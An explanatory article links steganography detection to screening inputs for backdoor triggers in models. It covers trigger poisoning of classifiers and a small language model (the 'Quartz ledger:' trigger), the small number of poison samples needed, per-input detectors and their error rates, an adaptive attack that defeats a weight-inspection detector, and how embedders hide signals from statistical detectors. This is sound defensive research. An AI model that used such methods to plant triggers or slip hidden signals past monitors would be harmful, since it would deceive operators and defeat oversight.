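# What steganalysis teaches about detecting inputs that trigger hidden model behaviour

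## Hidden messages, hidden triggers and how detection is scored

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, so that an onlooker does not suspect it exists. Cryptography, by contrast, scrambles the content of a message whose existence may be obvious. Steganalysis is the practice of telling objects that carry a hidden message from objects that do not. Steganography is ancient (Herodotus describes the Greeks learning of Xerxes' plans from writing under the wax of a tablet), but digital media offer far more places to hide messages, and since the 1990s a research field has developed around hiding methods and ways to detect them.

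Machine learning has a newer, similar problem. Someone can alter a model, usually by tampering with its training data, so that it misbehaves only when an input contains a particular feature. The model's operator wants to detect these inputs. Like a steganalyst, the operator is searching a large amount of innocent material for a small, deliberate signal, and the person who put it there may know how the search is done.

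### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard illustration of steganography in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through a Warden, who will put them in solitary confinement if he sees anything that looks like a plan or a cipher, so they have to hide their plans in innocent-looking letters. Simmons had a real case in mind, which Anderson and Petitcolas describe in *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998). The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to consider how the other's sensors might secretly transmit more than that.

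The sender starts with a cover, an unmodified image or text that could hold a message. The hidden message is called the payload, and researchers measure its size in bits, or in bits per pixel when they compare it with the size of the cover. A secret key shared by the sender and receiver determines where and how the payload is hidden. Hiding the payload in the cover produces a stego object, from which the receiver can extract the payload using only the key, without the original cover. "Embedder" can mean either the hiding method or the party using it.

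A very simple embedder hides a message by overwriting the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness. A greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels can hold 262,144 bits this way, or 32 kilobytes, and each pixel's brightness changes by at most one of 256 levels. Statistical tests can detect this change, although it is invisible to the eye.

A cover needs some natural randomness that the Warden cannot predict, such as the noise of a camera sensor. Böhme (2010), in *Advanced Statistical Steganalysis*, gives the digits of π as an example of an unsuitable cover, because the Warden can recompute however many the sender transmits and find the alterations. A passive Warden is limited to detection, inspecting what passes through and deciding whether it hides a payload, while an active Warden also alters it in the hope of destroying any payload.

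### Backdoored models and triggers

A backdoored model is one that somebody has altered so that a particular feature of the input, the trigger, activates a hidden behaviour. Inputs with this feature are called triggered inputs. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2022) dates the first demonstrations to 2017. In one, Gu and co-workers added a sunflower-like pattern to photographs of stop signs and labelled them "speed limit". A classifier that learns from such pictures still recognises an ordinary stop sign, but it classifies one with the pattern as a speed limit sign. The same researchers ran the attack on handwritten digits, poisoning a tenth of the training images. The backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean ones fell by only 0.17%.

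*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives an equally simple example for text. A small language model learns to answer questions about capital cities and to disregard a user's wrong guess. If the user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. Khilar then adds training examples that begin with "Quartz ledger:" and whose answers follow the user's guess, right or wrong. After that training, the model answers Quito when the same question begins with those two words.

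The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. Guo and colleagues compute it on test images from every class except the attacker's target, since an image that already belongs to the target class would count as a success for nothing. The rate is near 1.00 for a working backdoor of Khilar's kind, while accuracy on clean prompts stays at about 0.88, where it was before. Ordinary testing therefore gives the owner no reason for suspicion. (Papers on backdoors often call the misbehaviour itself the "payload", which is not what a steganographer means by the word; "hidden behaviour" avoids the clash.)

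| | Steganography | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Who hides the signal | The sender | The attacker, or anyone who knows the trigger |
| Who reads the signal | The receiver, with the key | The backdoored model |
| What the defender sees | Objects passing between sender and receiver | Inputs arriving at the model, and often the model's outputs |
| What the defender lacks | The key and the original cover | The trigger and any example of a triggered input |

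Guo and colleagues describe an attack by Li and co-workers that writes the trigger into the last binary digit of an image's pixels, the same place the simple embedder puts its message.

Hidden triggers differ from hidden messages in two important ways, one of which helps the attacker and the other the defender. A hidden message may run to thousands of bits, and longer messages are easier to detect. Under the square root law, described in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010), the amount one can safely hide grows only with the square root of the space available. A trigger usually has to convey only that the hidden behaviour should start, so the attacker can use much less signal. The defender's advantage is access to the receiver, which is the model itself. An operator can run the suspect model on an input and examine the output, whereas the Warden cannot watch how the second prisoner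 reacts to each letter.

### Training data, models and single inputs

Research on backdoor detection covers three separate tasks, and success at one of them is weak evidence about the others.

The earliest chance to catch a backdoor is in the training data, before the model learns from it, but very little of that data may be poisoned. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The smaller data sets used to adapt a finished model are easier to search. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined how each training example would change the model and removed every poisoned one in all their main tests, where a tenth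 of the examples were poisoned. Their figures for one of the four data sets imply that slightly over 40% of the examples they removed were clean. Losing some clean training data is tolerable, but wrongly flagging customers' questions would be more serious.

Searching the training data also requires having it. If another company trained the model, the buyer can only examine the finished model and test whether it contains a backdoor. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) points out that because the result covers the whole model, the operator can only trust the model or discard it. The result also no longer applies once somebody updates the model or attaches a new component.

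The remaining task is to decide whether each individual input contains a trigger. This would let an operator keep using a model of doubtful origin and divert only the suspicious inputs. Speed matters because the detector has to run before the user gets an answer. For language models, Wen and colleagues count the operator's standing instructions, retrieved documents and the output of software tools as input, along with the user's words, because any of them could contain a trigger. This task is the closest to the Warden's, and it is the subject from here on.

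The names for defences can be confusing because papers use them differently. Guo and colleagues use "data-level" defence to mean screening single inputs, while Zhao and colleagues use it to mean filtering training data.

### Two kinds of error

A detector that judges single inputs can make two kinds of error. The false-alarm rate, P_FA, is the share of innocent objects that it flags. The missed-detection rate, P_MD, is the share of stego objects or triggered inputs that it fails to flag. Most detectors compute a score for each object and flag everything above a threshold, so raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

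Steganalysts usually condense the pair into one number by choosing the threshold τ at which the average of the two errors is smallest:

$$P_E = \min_{\tau} \frac{P_{FA}(\tau) + P_{MD}(\tau)}{2}$$

A perfect detector has a P_E of 0, and one that guesses has a P_E of 0.5. For example, a detector that flags a random 30% of all objects raises a false alarm on 30% of covers and misses 70% of stego objects, which averages to 0.5. Any other percentage gives the same result. *Targeted Pooled Latent-Space Steganalysis Applied to Generative Steganography, with a Fix* (2025) attacks a scheme for hiding messages in pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. On a single picture, the detector's P_E was around 48%, barely better than guessing. P_E fell when the detector judged pictures in batches, but a change to the hiding scheme then brought it back to almost exactly 50%.

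The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve contains more information than P_E. It plots the detection rate (1 − P_MD) against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. Guessing gives the diagonal, and a good detector's curve rises steeply towards the top left corner. P_E depends only on the point where the curve is highest above the diagonal. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one. This area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

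The area under the ROC curve and P_E can both mislead. Böhme objects that the area averages over thresholds nobody would use in practice. Two curves can also cross, so that the better detector at one false-alarm rate is the worse one at another. P_E weights false alarms and missed detections equally, which makes it the error rate a detector would have if half of all objects carried a payload, but nobody expects half of the inputs to a deployed model to be triggered.

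### When triggered inputs are rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million inputs, of which 100 are triggered, and its detector catches 99% of triggered inputs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Its P_E is 0.01 or less, which is excellent by laboratory standards. The detector flags 99 of the 100 triggered inputs, but it also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 untriggered ones, which is about 100,000, so only about one flagged input in a thousand is triggered.

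Published results look worse under the same arithmetic. Wen and colleagues' detector compares the suspect model's output with the predictions of a small clean model. They report areas under the curve between 0.93 and 0.97 for four kinds of backdoor. When the detector is set to catch 95% of triggered inputs, its false-alarm rate is between 3.3% and 9.7%. In the imaginary service, it would flag 330,000 to 970,000 ordinary inputs to find 95 triggered ones.

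For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. Ker (2007) wrote that steganalysts could not reach that rate from a single cover, even using the best detectors of the time against weak embedders, unless the embedder had a glaring flaw. He proposed pooling evidence from many objects, which makes sense against prisoners who keep writing to each other. An attacker who needs the backdoor to work only once leaves much less evidence to pool.

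Rates this low are also hard to measure. Wen and colleagues' main test used 300 prompts, each in a clean and a triggered version. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would raise no false alarms on 300 clean prompts about one time in twenty. A researcher would need about 300,000 clean inputs, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in 100,000.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the operator does with flagged inputs. If they go to a slower but trusted model, a 1% false-alarm rate means that 1% of users wait a little longer. If a person has to read each one, or if a flag counts as evidence against the user, 100,000 false alarms are far too many.

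### Who knows whose method

These numbers mean little unless we know what the opponent knew. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs stated that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Steganographers adopted this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, so the hider must assume that the Warden has read the paper describing the embedder.

Taken literally, Kerckhoffs's principle is too strict. Beneš and Böhme (2024) observe in *Kerckhoffs in Prison* that if only the key is secret, the Warden also has the original cover and can compare it with the object in front of him. He then fails to detect the simple embedder that overwrites last digits only when every bit of the message happens to match the digit already there. For a message of m random bits, the chance of that is 2<sup>−m</sup>, or about one in a million at 20 bits. In the workable version,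 which Beneš and Böhme call the Kerckhoffs-in-prison principle, the Warden knows the embedder and the kind of source the covers come from, but not the key or the particular cover.

The same rule can be applied to the detector. A committed defender fixes a detection method before the attacker acts, so the attacker can plan around it. Defenders are in this position if they publish a detector, ship it in a product, or leave it running long enough for outsiders to probe it. Theorists have modelled this order of moves as a formal game. An adaptive attacker designs the signal with knowledge of the detection method.

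A detector can do very well on attacks its designer has never seen and still fail against an adaptive attacker. Khilar's experiments show this, although they inspected whole models rather than inputs. Khilar wrote a rule for reading trigger words out of a model's weights, froze it, and only then built new backdoors to test it on. The rule identified a correct piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. Khilar then acted as an attacker who knew the rule and trained models to keep the rule's statistic small. The rule failed on all eight of these models, while the attack success rate stayed at 1.00 and accuracy on clean prompts did not change.

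## How embedders hide a message at the least statistical cost

Least-significant-bit (LSB) replacement is a simple embedding method that overwrites the last binary digit of each pixel's brightness. It leaves a statistical trace because each pixel can move in only one direction. A pixel at brightness 100 can stay there or rise to 101, and a pixel at 101 can stay there or fall to 100. Brightness levels therefore form closed pairs, and a message of random bits divides the pixels in each pair equally between the two levels.

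Suppose 1,000 pixels of a cover have brightness 100 and 600 have brightness 101. Once the embedder has filled the whole image, each level has about 800 of the 1,600 pixels. Every pair evens out in the same way, so the histogram (the count of pixels at each brightness) has steps two levels wide, which ordinary photographs do not have. *Imperfect Stegosystems* (Filler, 2011) traces many accurate detectors to this asymmetry.

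A small change to the method, called LSB matching or ±1 embedding, removes the staircase. When a pixel's last digit does not match the message bit, the embedder adds or subtracts one at random, so 101 becomes either 100 or 102. The receiver still reads the message from the last digits. Butora (2021) explains in *Statistical Models for Image Steganography Explaining and Replacing Heuristics* why matching is harder to detect than replacement. Replacement shifts a pixel's expected value, which a Warden can estimate by removing noise from the image, whereas matching only adds variance, which is harder to estimate. Because a pixel can stay the same, rise by one or fall by one, it can also carry up to log<sub>2</sub> 3 bits (about 1.58) instead of one.

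Fairly simple statistical attacks can still detect LSB matching when the sender scatters the changes evenly over the image. Later embedders improved on it by making fewer changes and choosing better places for them.

### More bits per change

About half of all pixels already have the right last digit by chance, so hiding m bits directly takes m/2 changes on average. A sender whose message is shorter than the cover can make fewer changes by using error-correcting codes, which engineers normally use to repair damaged transmissions. Crandall proposed this method in 1998.

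The Hamming code, for example, hides three bits in seven pixels. Sender and receiver number the pixels from 1 to 7 in binary, from 001 to 111. To read the message, the receiver takes the pixels whose binary values end in 1 and adds up their numbers without carrying, so that each column gives 0 for an even count of ones and 1 for an odd count. If the values of pixels 2, 3 and 6 end in 1, their numbers, 010, 011 and 110, add up to 111. To send 101 instead, the sender has to change the sum by 010, which is the number of pixel 2. Flipping the last digit of that pixel's value to 0 leaves 011 and 110, which add up to 101.

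Each nonzero error matches the number of exactly one pixel, so the sender only has to flip that pixel. One time in eight the error is zero and no flip is needed. On average, the sender makes 7/8 of a change to hide three bits. That is 3.4 bits per change, compared with 2 for direct embedding. The receiver doesn't need to know which pixel changed. Larger versions hide m bits in 2<sup>m</sup> − 1 pixels with at most one change. Westfeld used the technique in F5, an embedder for JPEG images.

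Better codes exist. At the same payload of 3/7 of a bit per pixel, the theoretical limit for very large covers is about 4.9 bits per change.

### A cost for every pixel

An altered pixel is easier to spot in a clear sky than in a gravel path, but counting changes treats both as equally risky. Modern embedders therefore assign each pixel i a cost r_i for changing it, and the distortion is the sum of the costs of the changed pixels. Pixels that must not change, perhaps because they lie in an overexposed area with no noise, get an infinite cost, and steganographers call them wet.

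Let p_i be the probability that the sender changes pixel i. The expected distortion is then the sum of p_i r_i. The room for the message comes from the sender's freedom to choose which pixels to change, and information theory measures that freedom by the binary entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0 for a pixel that never changes and 1 bit for a pixel that changes half the time. By a theorem of Gel'fand and Pinsker, the receiver can do without the original cover at no loss of payload. A payload-limited sender, who has a message of m bits and wants to hide it at the lowest cost, therefore faces this problem:

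$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i H(p_i) = m$$

At the best solution, an extra sliver of payload must cost the same at every pixel where the sender could put it. Otherwise the sender could save by moving payload from one pixel to another. The slope of H at p is log<sub>2</sub>((1 − p)/p), so this condition makes ln((1 − p_i)/p_i) proportional to r_i. Writing L for the factor of proportionality and solving for p_i gives

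$$p_i = \frac{e^{-L r_i}}{1+e^{-L r_i}}$$

L is a single number for the whole image. Raising it lowers every probability and therefore the payload, so a computer can find the L that gives the intended payload by repeatedly halving an interval.

If four pixels have costs 1, 1, 5 and 5, and L = 1, each low-cost pixel changes with probability 0.269 and each high-cost pixel with probability 0.0067. Each low-cost pixel carries 0.84 bits and each high-cost pixel 0.06, for a total of about 1.8 bits at an expected cost of 0.60. Spreading the same payload evenly would change every pixel with probability 0.094, at an expected cost of 1.13. The lower-cost solution makes more changes on average, 0.55 against 0.38. Using only the two low-cost pixels would have an expected cost of 0.63, so occasionally changing a high-cost pixel reduces the total.

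The sender can also fix the distortion and hide as many bits as that limit allows, so a noisy photograph carries a longer message than a smooth one. In Filler's tests, this distortion-limited sender was harder to detect than one who fixed the message length, at payloads up to 0.5 bits per pixel.

### Syndrome-trellis codes

The formula gives probabilities, but the sender still needs a way to choose changes that convey a particular message. Syndrome coding does this by generalising the Hamming method. Sender and receiver share a matrix H of zeros and ones, with a row for each message bit and a column for each pixel. If y is the list of last digits in the stego object, the receiver computes the message as Hy, modulo 2. Many y give the right message, and the sender wants the one with the lowest distortion. A random matrix would let the sender get close to the theoretical limit, but the time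 to find the best y grows exponentially with the size of the cover.

Filler, Judas and Fridrich solved this problem with syndrome-trellis codes, for which Binghamton University's *Syndrome-Trellis Codes Toolbox* offers free software. They build H from copies of one small block, each placed to the right of the last and one row lower. With a block of two rows and two columns, the top of the matrix looks like this:

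$$\hat H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0&0&0&\cdots\\1&1&1&0&0&0&\cdots\\0&0&1&1&1&0&\cdots\\ \vdots&&&&&&\ddots\end{pmatrix}$$

The first message bit is the last binary digit of pixel 1. The second is 1 if an odd number of the pixels 1, 2 and 3 end in 1, and the third depends in the same way on pixels 3, 4 and 5. Each pixel affects at most two neighbouring message bits, so the sender can encode the message from left to right.

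Suppose the first three pixels have last digits 0, 1 and 1 and costs 1, 1 and 5, and the message begins 1, 0. The search goes through the pixels in order and records the lowest cost of reaching each combination of values that the first two message bits could have so far.

| Message bits 1 and 2 so far | After pixel 1 | After pixel 2 | After pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 0, 1 | – | 0 | – |
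| 1, 0 | – | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

No pixel after pixel 2 can affect the first message bit, so the search drops both combinations in which that bit is 0, even though one of them has a cost of 0. Two routes then lead to the combination 1, 0 after pixel 3. One changes pixels 1 and 3 at a cost of 6, and the other changes pixels 1 and 2 at a cost of 2. The search keeps only the second route, because any later change would add the same amount to both. At the end, it traces the lowest-cost route backwards to find the stego digits, which here are 1, 0 and 1. These give the message bits 1 and 0 at a cost of 2.

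A trellis is a diagram of all these routes, with a column of combinations for each pixel and lines joining neighbouring columns. The Viterbi algorithm keeps only the lowest-cost route to each point, and so finds the lowest-cost y that the matrix allows. A block with h rows needs 2<sup>h</sup> combinations per column, so the running time grows exponentially with h but linearly with the number of pixels. Filler recommends values of h from 6 to 15. Processing a million-pixel cover took one to five seconds on a single processor core of the time. The receiver needs the matrix but not the costs, so the sender can change the costs between images without telling the receiver.

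Filler measures how far a code falls short of the theoretical limit by the share of payload it loses at a given distortion. In the plots, this loss is roughly 2% to 16% for blocks of 8 to 12 rows, and it is larger for small payloads and shorter blocks. Sometimes the code cannot embed the message without changing a "wet" pixel, one that the sender must leave unchanged. With 80% of pixels wet and a block of 10 rows, this happened in about 24% of 1,000 trials at half a bit per usable pixel, and in 0.9% of trials at a quarter of a bit. The sender can then shuffle the pixels and try again. For ±1 embedding, the sender runs the code twice, once for each of the last two binary digits of the pixels.

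### Where the costs come from

With the coding problem nearly solved, embedders came to differ mainly in the costs they assigned to changes. HUGO, which Filler developed with Pevný and Bas for a 2010 contest called Break Our Steganographic System (BOSS), counts how often each combination of differences between neighbouring pixels occurs in the image. The more a change disturbs these counts, the higher its cost. Common combinations get more weight than rare ones, which tend to come from complicated parts of a picture.

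WOW (wavelet obtained weights) sets costs without such a description, using filters that respond to detail in several directions. The cost is high wherever the image is predictable in at least one of those directions. WOW therefore avoids the edge of a wall, where pixels are predictable along the edge, though not across it. Grass has a low cost because it is unpredictable in every direction.

Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014), in *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, put the same idea into a simpler formula. Their embedder for ordinary pixel images is S-UNIWARD. It compares a cover X with a stego object Y through three wavelet filters, one each for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail:

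$$D(X,Y)=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\left|W^{(k)}_{uv}(X)-W^{(k)}_{uv}(Y)\right|}{c+\left|W^{(k)}_{uv}(X)\right|}$$

W<sup>(k)</sup><sub>uv</sub> is the output of filter k at position (u, v), and c is a constant that prevents division by zero. A change adds little to D where all three filters already give large outputs, as they do in texture, but a lot where any one output is close to zero. The cost of a pixel is the value of D when only that pixel changes. Adding up these costs ignores interactions between changes to neighbouring pixels, but it lets the sender use syndrome-trellis codes. In a picture of a building, HUGO placed many of its changes along the edges of pillars, while S-UNIWARD kept to the textured areas.

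MiPOD starts from the Warden's side. *Content-Adaptive Steganography by Minimizing Statistical Detectability* models the noise in each pixel as Gaussian, with a variance σ_i² that the embedder estimates from the image. The model is simple enough to give an exact formula for the power of the best possible detector of LSB matching. The embedder then chooses the change probabilities that make this power as small as possible. Butora gives the quantity that it minimises, the deflection, as

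$$\delta^2 \propto \sum_i p_i^2 I_i,\qquad I_i\approx\frac{1}{\sigma_i^4}$$

Here p_i is the probability of a change in each direction, and I_i, the Fisher information, measures how much a change to pixel i helps the detector. Doubling the typical size of the noise divides I_i by sixteen. MiPOD therefore also concentrates changes in noisy areas, but it does so because of a stated model.

### How often detectors catch them

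Holub and colleagues tested S-UNIWARD on BOSSbase, a collection of 10,000 greyscale photographs of 512 by 512 pixels from eight cameras. Their detector was a classifier trained on a rich model, a set of 34,671 statistics of image noise. At 0.4 bits per pixel, the detector's P_E against S-UNIWARD was 19.8%. WOW did about as well as S-UNIWARD, HUGO was easier to detect, and LSB matching without costs was much easier.

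Butora later tested several embedders against stronger detectors. One detector combined a rich model with an estimate of which pixels the embedder was likely to change. Others were neural networks, which Butora trained on BOSSbase and a second collection, with all images reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. HILL, another embedder in these tests, computes its costs with one filter that isolates fine detail and two that smooth the result.

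| Embedder | Images | Detector | P_E at 0.1 bits per pixel | P_E at 0.4 bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOW | BOSSbase | Rich model | 41.1% | 21.4% |
| WOW | BOSSbase | Rich model with likely changes | 32.3% | 16.4% |
| HILL | BOSSbase | Rich model with likely changes | 39.1% | 22.9% |
| MiPOD | BOSSbase | Rich model with likely changes | 38.0% | 21.4% |
| WOW | Reduced images | Better of two neural networks | 24.2% | 9.0% |
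| HILL | Reduced images | Better of two neural networks | 31.6% | 13.6% |
| MiPOD | Reduced images | Better of two neural networks | 29.5% | 11.1% |

The MiPOD figures come from a version without one of its smoothing steps, so they probably understate the full design's performance. The results for reduced images are not directly comparable with those for BOSSbase, because smaller images have fewer pixels for the sender to change and the Warden to analyse. The first two rows are easier to compare, and they show that concentrating changes in texture also helps a well-informed Warden detect them. Knowing where WOW prefers to make its changes lowers the detector's error by 5 percentage points at the larger payload and by almost 9 at the smaller one.

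### Why low distortion does not guarantee low detectability

Designers usually choose costs by intuition and adjust them until a current detector performs poorly. *Efficient Steganography in JPEG Images by Minimizing Performance of Optimal Detector* criticises this practice for yielding very little insight beyond the test results. Success against one detector also may not carry over to the next, as the history of S-UNIWARD's constant c shows.

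In the first version of S-UNIWARD, c was about 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. Such a small constant made the costs extremely sensitive to the image, and streaks of pixels with high and low change probabilities alternated across it. The setting still looked good against the rich-model detector, which had a P_E of 20.0% at 0.4 bits per pixel. Holub and colleagues built a detector to exploit the streaks. It estimated each pixel's change probability from the stego object, then compared the differences between neighbouring pixels in the low-probability streaks with those in the high-probability ones. The low-probability pixels served as a sample of the untouched image. With only 63 statistics, this detector reached a P_E of 2.0%. Setting c to 1 raised its error to 45.2% and left the rich-model result almost unchanged, at 19.8%.

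A JPEG file stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as 64 frequency coefficients, rounded to whole numbers. A sender who has the unrounded image can hide bits by rounding some coefficients the other way. Embedding schemes usually rate each change by the extra rounding error it adds, so changing a coefficient exactly halfway between two whole numbers is rated at zero. With some ways of computing the coefficients, these halfway values cluster in four of the 64 frequencies, so the changes concentrate there. Holub and colleagues found that, at high JPEG quality, P_E stayed at about 25% to 30% for small and medium payloads, when it should have climbed towards 50% as the payload shrank. They largely fixed this by forbidding changes to the halfway values in those four frequencies.

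Even with better costs, minimising distortion would not account for how quickly detectability grows. Expected distortion grows in proportion to the change probabilities, while detectability, at least for small payloads, grows with their squares. Raising a pixel's change probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds the same expected distortion as raising it from 0 to 0.1, but adds three times as much to the square. Butora argues that minimising distortion makes embedders "overly adaptive", which makes them easier to detect for a Warden who can estimate the change probabilities.

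Butora tested how much this matters by keeping the costs of existing embedders and replacing the quantity they minimise. The method assumes that each embedder's probabilities are about right at one payload, typically near the one its designers tuned it for. Butora calculated each pixel's Fisher information from those probabilities and used it to minimise deflection at all other payloads. For HILL, the error of the better neural network rose from 38.9% to 41.9% at 0.05 bits per pixel, but there was hardly any gain at 0.4 bits per pixel. UED, an embedder for JPEG images, improved far more, with the error rising from 11.7% to 23.9% at 0.1 bits per non-zero coefficient and moderate image quality.

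An embedder based on a statistical model still depends on how well it estimates the noise. When Butora replaced MiPOD's variance estimates with ones derived from HILL's costs, the better neural network's detection error at 0.4 bits per pixel rose from 11.1% to 14.2%. *Detectability-based JPEG steganography modeling the processing pipeline* reports that embedders of MiPOD's type usually do worse than cost-based ones on JPEG images and links this to poor variance estimates. MiPOD's formula also describes the best detector only for its Gaussian model, so a detector that uses properties of real images outside that model can do better.

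### The alternative of exact imitation

All the embedders above modify an existing cover, so the result differs statistically from untouched images. Two older ideas avoid this difference. In cover selection, sender and receiver share a secret function that turns any image into a short string of bits. The sender searches through genuine photographs until one produces the message, then sends it unmodified. But a 20-bit message would take about a million photographs on average, and each further bit doubles the number.

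Cover synthesis creates the image from the message. If sender and receiver had a perfect compression program for photographs, every random string of bits would decompress into a plausible photograph. The sender could decompress an encrypted message into a photograph, and the receiver could recover the message by compressing the photograph again. The stego objects would follow exactly the same distribution as the covers, so no detector could do better than guessing. Building such a program would require knowing the probability of every possible photograph, which nobody does.

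Modifying an existing cover avoids that requirement, but it gives no guarantee about how often the message will be detected. Theorists measure the gap between the distributions of covers and stego objects by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. If a sender could show that the divergence was at most 0.1, a Warden who tolerates no false alarms would miss at least e<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 90%, of stego objects, whatever detector the Warden used. Low distortion doesn't establish such a bound, so senders have to rely on tests against current detectors. In 2011 Filler found most of the new cost-based embedders undetectable at payloads up to 0.2 bits per pixel. Ten years later, on smaller images, Butora's neural networks reduced P_E to 21.7% for HILL at 0.2 bits per pixel.

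## How detectors learn to find traces of embedding

A Warden can catch last-digit replacement with one well-chosen statistic, such as how evenly pixels are split between the two brightness levels in each pair. Embedders that keep to textured areas leave only weaker traces, so steganalysts began computing thousands of weak statistics for each image and training a classifier to combine them, using many covers and stego objects as examples. Since about 2016, they have increasingly used neural networks that learn the statistics from the examples.

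### Filtering out the picture

The brightness of a photograph can vary by 200 levels between a wall and its shadow, so a change of one level is tiny by comparison. But most of the variation is predictable, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. If the detector predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the prediction error, the picture largely disappears and the noise remains. Steganalysts call this error the noise residual.

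One simple prediction is the average of the pixels to the left and right. Doubling the error to avoid fractions gives

$$z_j = x_{j-1}-2x_j+x_{j+1}$$

where x_j is the brightness of pixel j. This is a high-pass filter, meaning that it suppresses slow changes in brightness and lets rapid ones through. Wherever brightness is constant or rises at a steady rate, z is exactly zero.

Here is a row of eight pixels before and after an embedder raises pixel 4 by one level:

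| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | 50 | 53 | 56 | 60 | 63 | 66 | 70 | 73 |
| Residual of cover | – | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | – |
| Stego object | 50 | 53 | 56 | 61 | 63 | 66 | 70 | 73 |
| Residual of stego object | – | 0 | 2 | −3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | – |

Brightness spans 23 levels in this short row, while the cover's residuals stay between −1 and 1. The single change shifts three residuals, by +1, −2 and +1. Real photographs are noisier, and many untouched pixels have a residual of −3, so one residual can't prove that an image was altered. The detector has to measure how often each pattern of residuals occurs across the whole image.

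### The spatial rich model

*Rich Models for Steganalysis of Digital Images* (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012) introduced the standard way of counting these patterns. Its spatial rich model combines many smaller sets of statistics, called submodels, each based on a different filter or degree of rounding.

A submodel begins by simplifying the residuals. It divides each one by a step size q, rounds the result to a whole number, and replaces anything beyond a limit T by the limit itself:

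$$r_j=\mathrm{trunc}_T\big(\mathrm{round}(z_j/q)\big)$$

With T = 2, the value the rich model uses, every residual becomes −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. In the example, with q = 1 for simplicity, the only effect is to turn −3 into −2. (For this filter the rich model uses steps of 2, 3 and 4. Larger steps suit rougher textures, where a small step would push most residuals to the limit.)

The submodel then counts how often each combination of four neighbouring residuals occurs. The result is a co-occurrence matrix, a table with one entry, or bin, for each combination. The six residuals in the example form three overlapping groups:

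| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | (0, 1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1, −1) |
| Stego object | (0, 2, −2, 1) | (2, −2, 1, 1) | (−2, 1, 1, −1) |

Changing one pixel moved all three groups to different bins. Counting residuals in groups instead of one at a time lets the table capture how noise at one pixel depends on noise at the next. Cameras and image processing create these dependencies, and embedding weakens them.

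The low limit T keeps the table small. Five possible values give 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 bins, and a 512 by 512 pixel image contains about 260,000 horizontal groups, or roughly 400 per bin. A limit of 10 would give 194,481 bins with an average of little more than one group each, so the counts would mostly reflect chance.

Symmetrisation shrinks the table further. A mirrored photograph is still a plausible photograph, and its negative has similar noise, so the model merges groups that differ only in direction or sign. Group 2 of the cover, read backwards, is (1, 0, −1, 1). Reversing the signs gives (−1, 0, 1, −1), which is group 3, so both groups count towards the same bin. Most combinations merge in sets of four. A few are their own mirror image or negative and merge in smaller sets, which leaves 169 bins, slightly more than a quarter of 625.

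### Many filters at once

A single filter works poorly in some parts of an image. For example, the average of a pixel's left and right neighbours is a bad prediction next to a vertical edge. *Stegomalware* (2021), a survey of hidden malicious code and its detection, lists five classes of filter in the rich model. First-, second- and third-order filters compare two, three and four pixels in a line. Square filters use a block of pixels around the one they predict, and edge filters use part of such a block, so the prediction can come from one side of an edge.

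The model also includes non-linear filters, which compute several residuals at the same pixel and keep only the smallest or the largest. Suppose a pixel lies just to the left of a bright wall, and its differences from the neighbours on the right, left, top and bottom are 80, −1, 1 and 0. The largest, 80, reflects only the edge, while the smallest, −1, still carries information about the noise. Reversing the signs of an image turns minimums into maximums, so the model merges the two tables. Merging mirror images as well leaves 325 bins.

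The full model has 34,671 statistics, or features, divided among 106 submodels, according to DDE Lab's *Feature Extractors for Steganalysis* (2011), a collection of free software from Fridrich's group at Binghamton University. Seventeen submodels contain two tables of 169 bins each, and the other 89 contain one table of 325 bins. A smaller version, with only one step size per filter, has 12,753 features.

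The rich model's best-known predecessor, SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix), had 686 features. SPAM uses only differences between adjacent pixels, cut off at −3 and 3, and takes them three in a row. This gives 7<sup>3</sup> = 343 combinations, which SPAM records once for the horizontal and vertical directions together and once for the diagonals. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018), which applies both sets of features to manipulated inputs for image classifiers, treats the rich model as an extension of SPAM.

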